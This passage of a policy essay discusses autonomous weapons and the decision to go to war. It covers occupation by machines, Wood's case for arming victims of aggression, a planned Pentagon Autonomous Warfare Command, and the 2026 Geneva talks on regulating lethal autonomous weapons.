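It would also be hard to persuade governments to accept the proposal. A leader would have to tell soldiers' families that the state had put the soldiers in danger partly to make itself more cautious. A government could comply by sending a few dozen people to a well-protected base. The rule would not cover remotely piloted drones like the Reaper, because a person chooses their targets. As written, it would apply even to a country defending itself. Ukraine's 28-robot assault looks like the kind of operation the proposal would forbid, although Ukraine is the victim of an invasion and short of soldiers.

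### Could machines control a country?

The argument about weaker states rests on reasoning and historical comparison, because no country has yet occupied another with autonomous forces. The evidence on remotely piloted drones is mixed, and autonomous weapons may be less popular with voters.

Local resistance could defeat an occupation by machines even if the machines worked well. Residents could block roads, steal parts, jam radio links or refuse to cooperate. Insurgents could buy the same cheap drones that destroy robots in Ukraine. Occupiers need to know who is planning attacks, and people usually share that information with someone they trust to protect them. Caverley's criticism of American firepower in Iraq would also apply, since voters may prefer to send machines even where only soldiers can win people over.

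Machines might be better at keeping an unpopular government in power. Regimes that depend on foreign support can collapse when their soldiers stop fighting, as Afghanistan's did in August 2021. Robots do not desert, so a foreign state could protect a client government whose own army would not fight for it. But the client would then depend on that state for repairs, software and ammunition, and might fall soon after those supplies stopped.

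An autonomous army would also need ports, airfields and fuel, often in neighbouring countries. Allies whose leaders fear retaliation would have reason to refuse to provide these. Replacing infantry with machines would not protect the people at such bases, as the war on Iran showed. It also would not protect the intervening country's own oil plants and airports.

### Sending machines to a victim of aggression

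*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* (Wood, 2022) reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Drawing on the philosopher Maciej Zając, Wood argues that strong states could already fight wars without losing soldiers but rarely do. The United States could bomb the Bahamas, Barbados or Grenada until they surrendered, and casualties are not what stops it. He thinks the political, economic and moral costs are enough to prevent such wars.

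Grenada is a poor example, since the United States invaded it in 1983 and lost 19 service members. The larger problem is that bombing an island does not give the attacker control of it. Someone has to govern it afterwards, and soldiers doing that can die. The risk to soldiers may therefore be part of why conquest is rare, and autonomous ground forces would reduce that risk.

Wood also argues that governments undeterred by economic and political costs are usually undeterred by their own soldiers' deaths. He points to Russia, which kept fighting in Ukraine despite enormous losses. But after an unpopular call-up of about 300,000 reservists in September 2022, Russia relied heavily on well-paid volunteers and prisoners. This suggests that its leaders worry about which families lose soldiers, even if they accept many deaths.

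If making war safer for soldiers is wrong, he adds, then body armour and field hospitals are wrong too. The comparison works for robots that carry supplies, which also make a deployment less dangerous. It is weaker for an army of machines, because a government that issues body armour still has to send people.

Wood's strongest point is that some wars ought to happen. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed with simple weapons murdered at least 500,000 people in about 100 days. Bill Clinton later said that outside action could have saved at least a third of the lives lost. Wood blames the failure to act on the American deaths in Somalia a year earlier. He argues that governments would have needed less political will if they could have sent machines instead of soldiers.

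Stopping the genocide would have meant guarding churches and roadblocks and telling killers from their neighbours. Machines that could do that could also police an occupied city, so most machines that would make humanitarian rescue easier would also make conquest easier. The public might not support a rescue either, since Americans in Walsh and Schulzke's experiments were unenthusiastic about using force to stop atrocities, even with drones.

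Wood's other proposal is to give autonomous weapons to a country under attack. After Russia's invasion in 2022, NATO states sent Ukraine weapons but no combat units, because fighting Russian troops directly could have started a much larger war. Autonomous weapons might provide much of the help that soldiers would, with less risk of escalation. They also need fewer operators, which helps a country with a smaller population than its attacker.

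Ukraine's experience partly supports him. Western arms have not drawn NATO into the war, and ground robots now do work that would otherwise endanger Ukrainian soldiers. But the advantage depends on who operates the weapons. If Ukrainians operate them, sending the weapons is ordinary military aid, which states can also give to rebels or an aggressor. If the donor operates them, Russia could reasonably say the donor is fighting.

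Wood calls such help "force short of war". This description is attractive to a government that wants to avoid a vote in its legislature. Under the Trump administration's reasoning about the boat strikes, a president could send autonomous weapons to attack or defend a weak government without a vote in Congress.

### The Pentagon's new command

On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the American military's 12th combatant command, according to Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*. Combatant commands direct forces from several services, as Central Command does in the Middle East.

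A Pentagon memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command is to work with industry to build affordable uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers, "while winning the cost exchange", a response to the problem of firing million-dollar missiles at cheap drones. The Pentagon also wants new careers in robotics, which suggests that it expects machines to change what service members do as well as how many it needs.

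The plan covers the supply of weapons, and the announced mission sets no limits on when a president may use them. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, so Congress could attach conditions, such as public reports on autonomous operations. But the two officials who wrote the memo noted that the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

Hegseth named the project after the Battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English archers defeated a larger French army. The longbow helped England win that battle, but England could not hold France, and Vincent points out that France eventually won the Hundred Years' War.

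### The Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026 the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to prepare an international instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. Some governments objected to the word "negotiate", so the text uses "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

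The talks follow a report that government experts adopted on 4 September. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator's intervention. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that this might cover a sensor that is merely able to feed data to such a weapon. A Reaper whose crew chooses each target falls outside the definition, so the rules would not have affected most of the American drone campaigns of the past two decades.

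The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' earlier draft of possible rules, would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. It also calls for human judgement and control, legal reviews, and limits on the weapons' targets and on where and for how long they operate. These provisions may add little to existing humanitarian law. According to a UN transcript, Turkey said that the September report's references to human control created no legal standard beyond that law.

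All of this concerns how a state fights, not whether it may start a war, so a government could follow every rule in the draft while invading a neighbour. The UN Charter separately forbids states to use force against one another, whatever weapons they use, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. The conference president, Julien Thoni, told reporters that the new talks should work out which weapons humanitarian law forbids. Campaigners who called the result too weak spoke mainly about the danger to civilians.

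The rules could still make some interventions harder. One measure in the draft would confine autonomous weapons to a defined area and to military objects. If the final text includes this and states obey it, an occupier's machines could guard a base against vehicles, but apparently could not shoot a person at a checkpoint unless a soldier or remote operator made the decision. That would preserve much of the labour cost of occupation.

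Controls on the decision to go to war would have to come mainly from national law, which often refers to people rather than machines. A German court, for example, may one day have to decide whether a soldier who switches on a machine and leaves it to fight for a month is still taking part in an armed operation.
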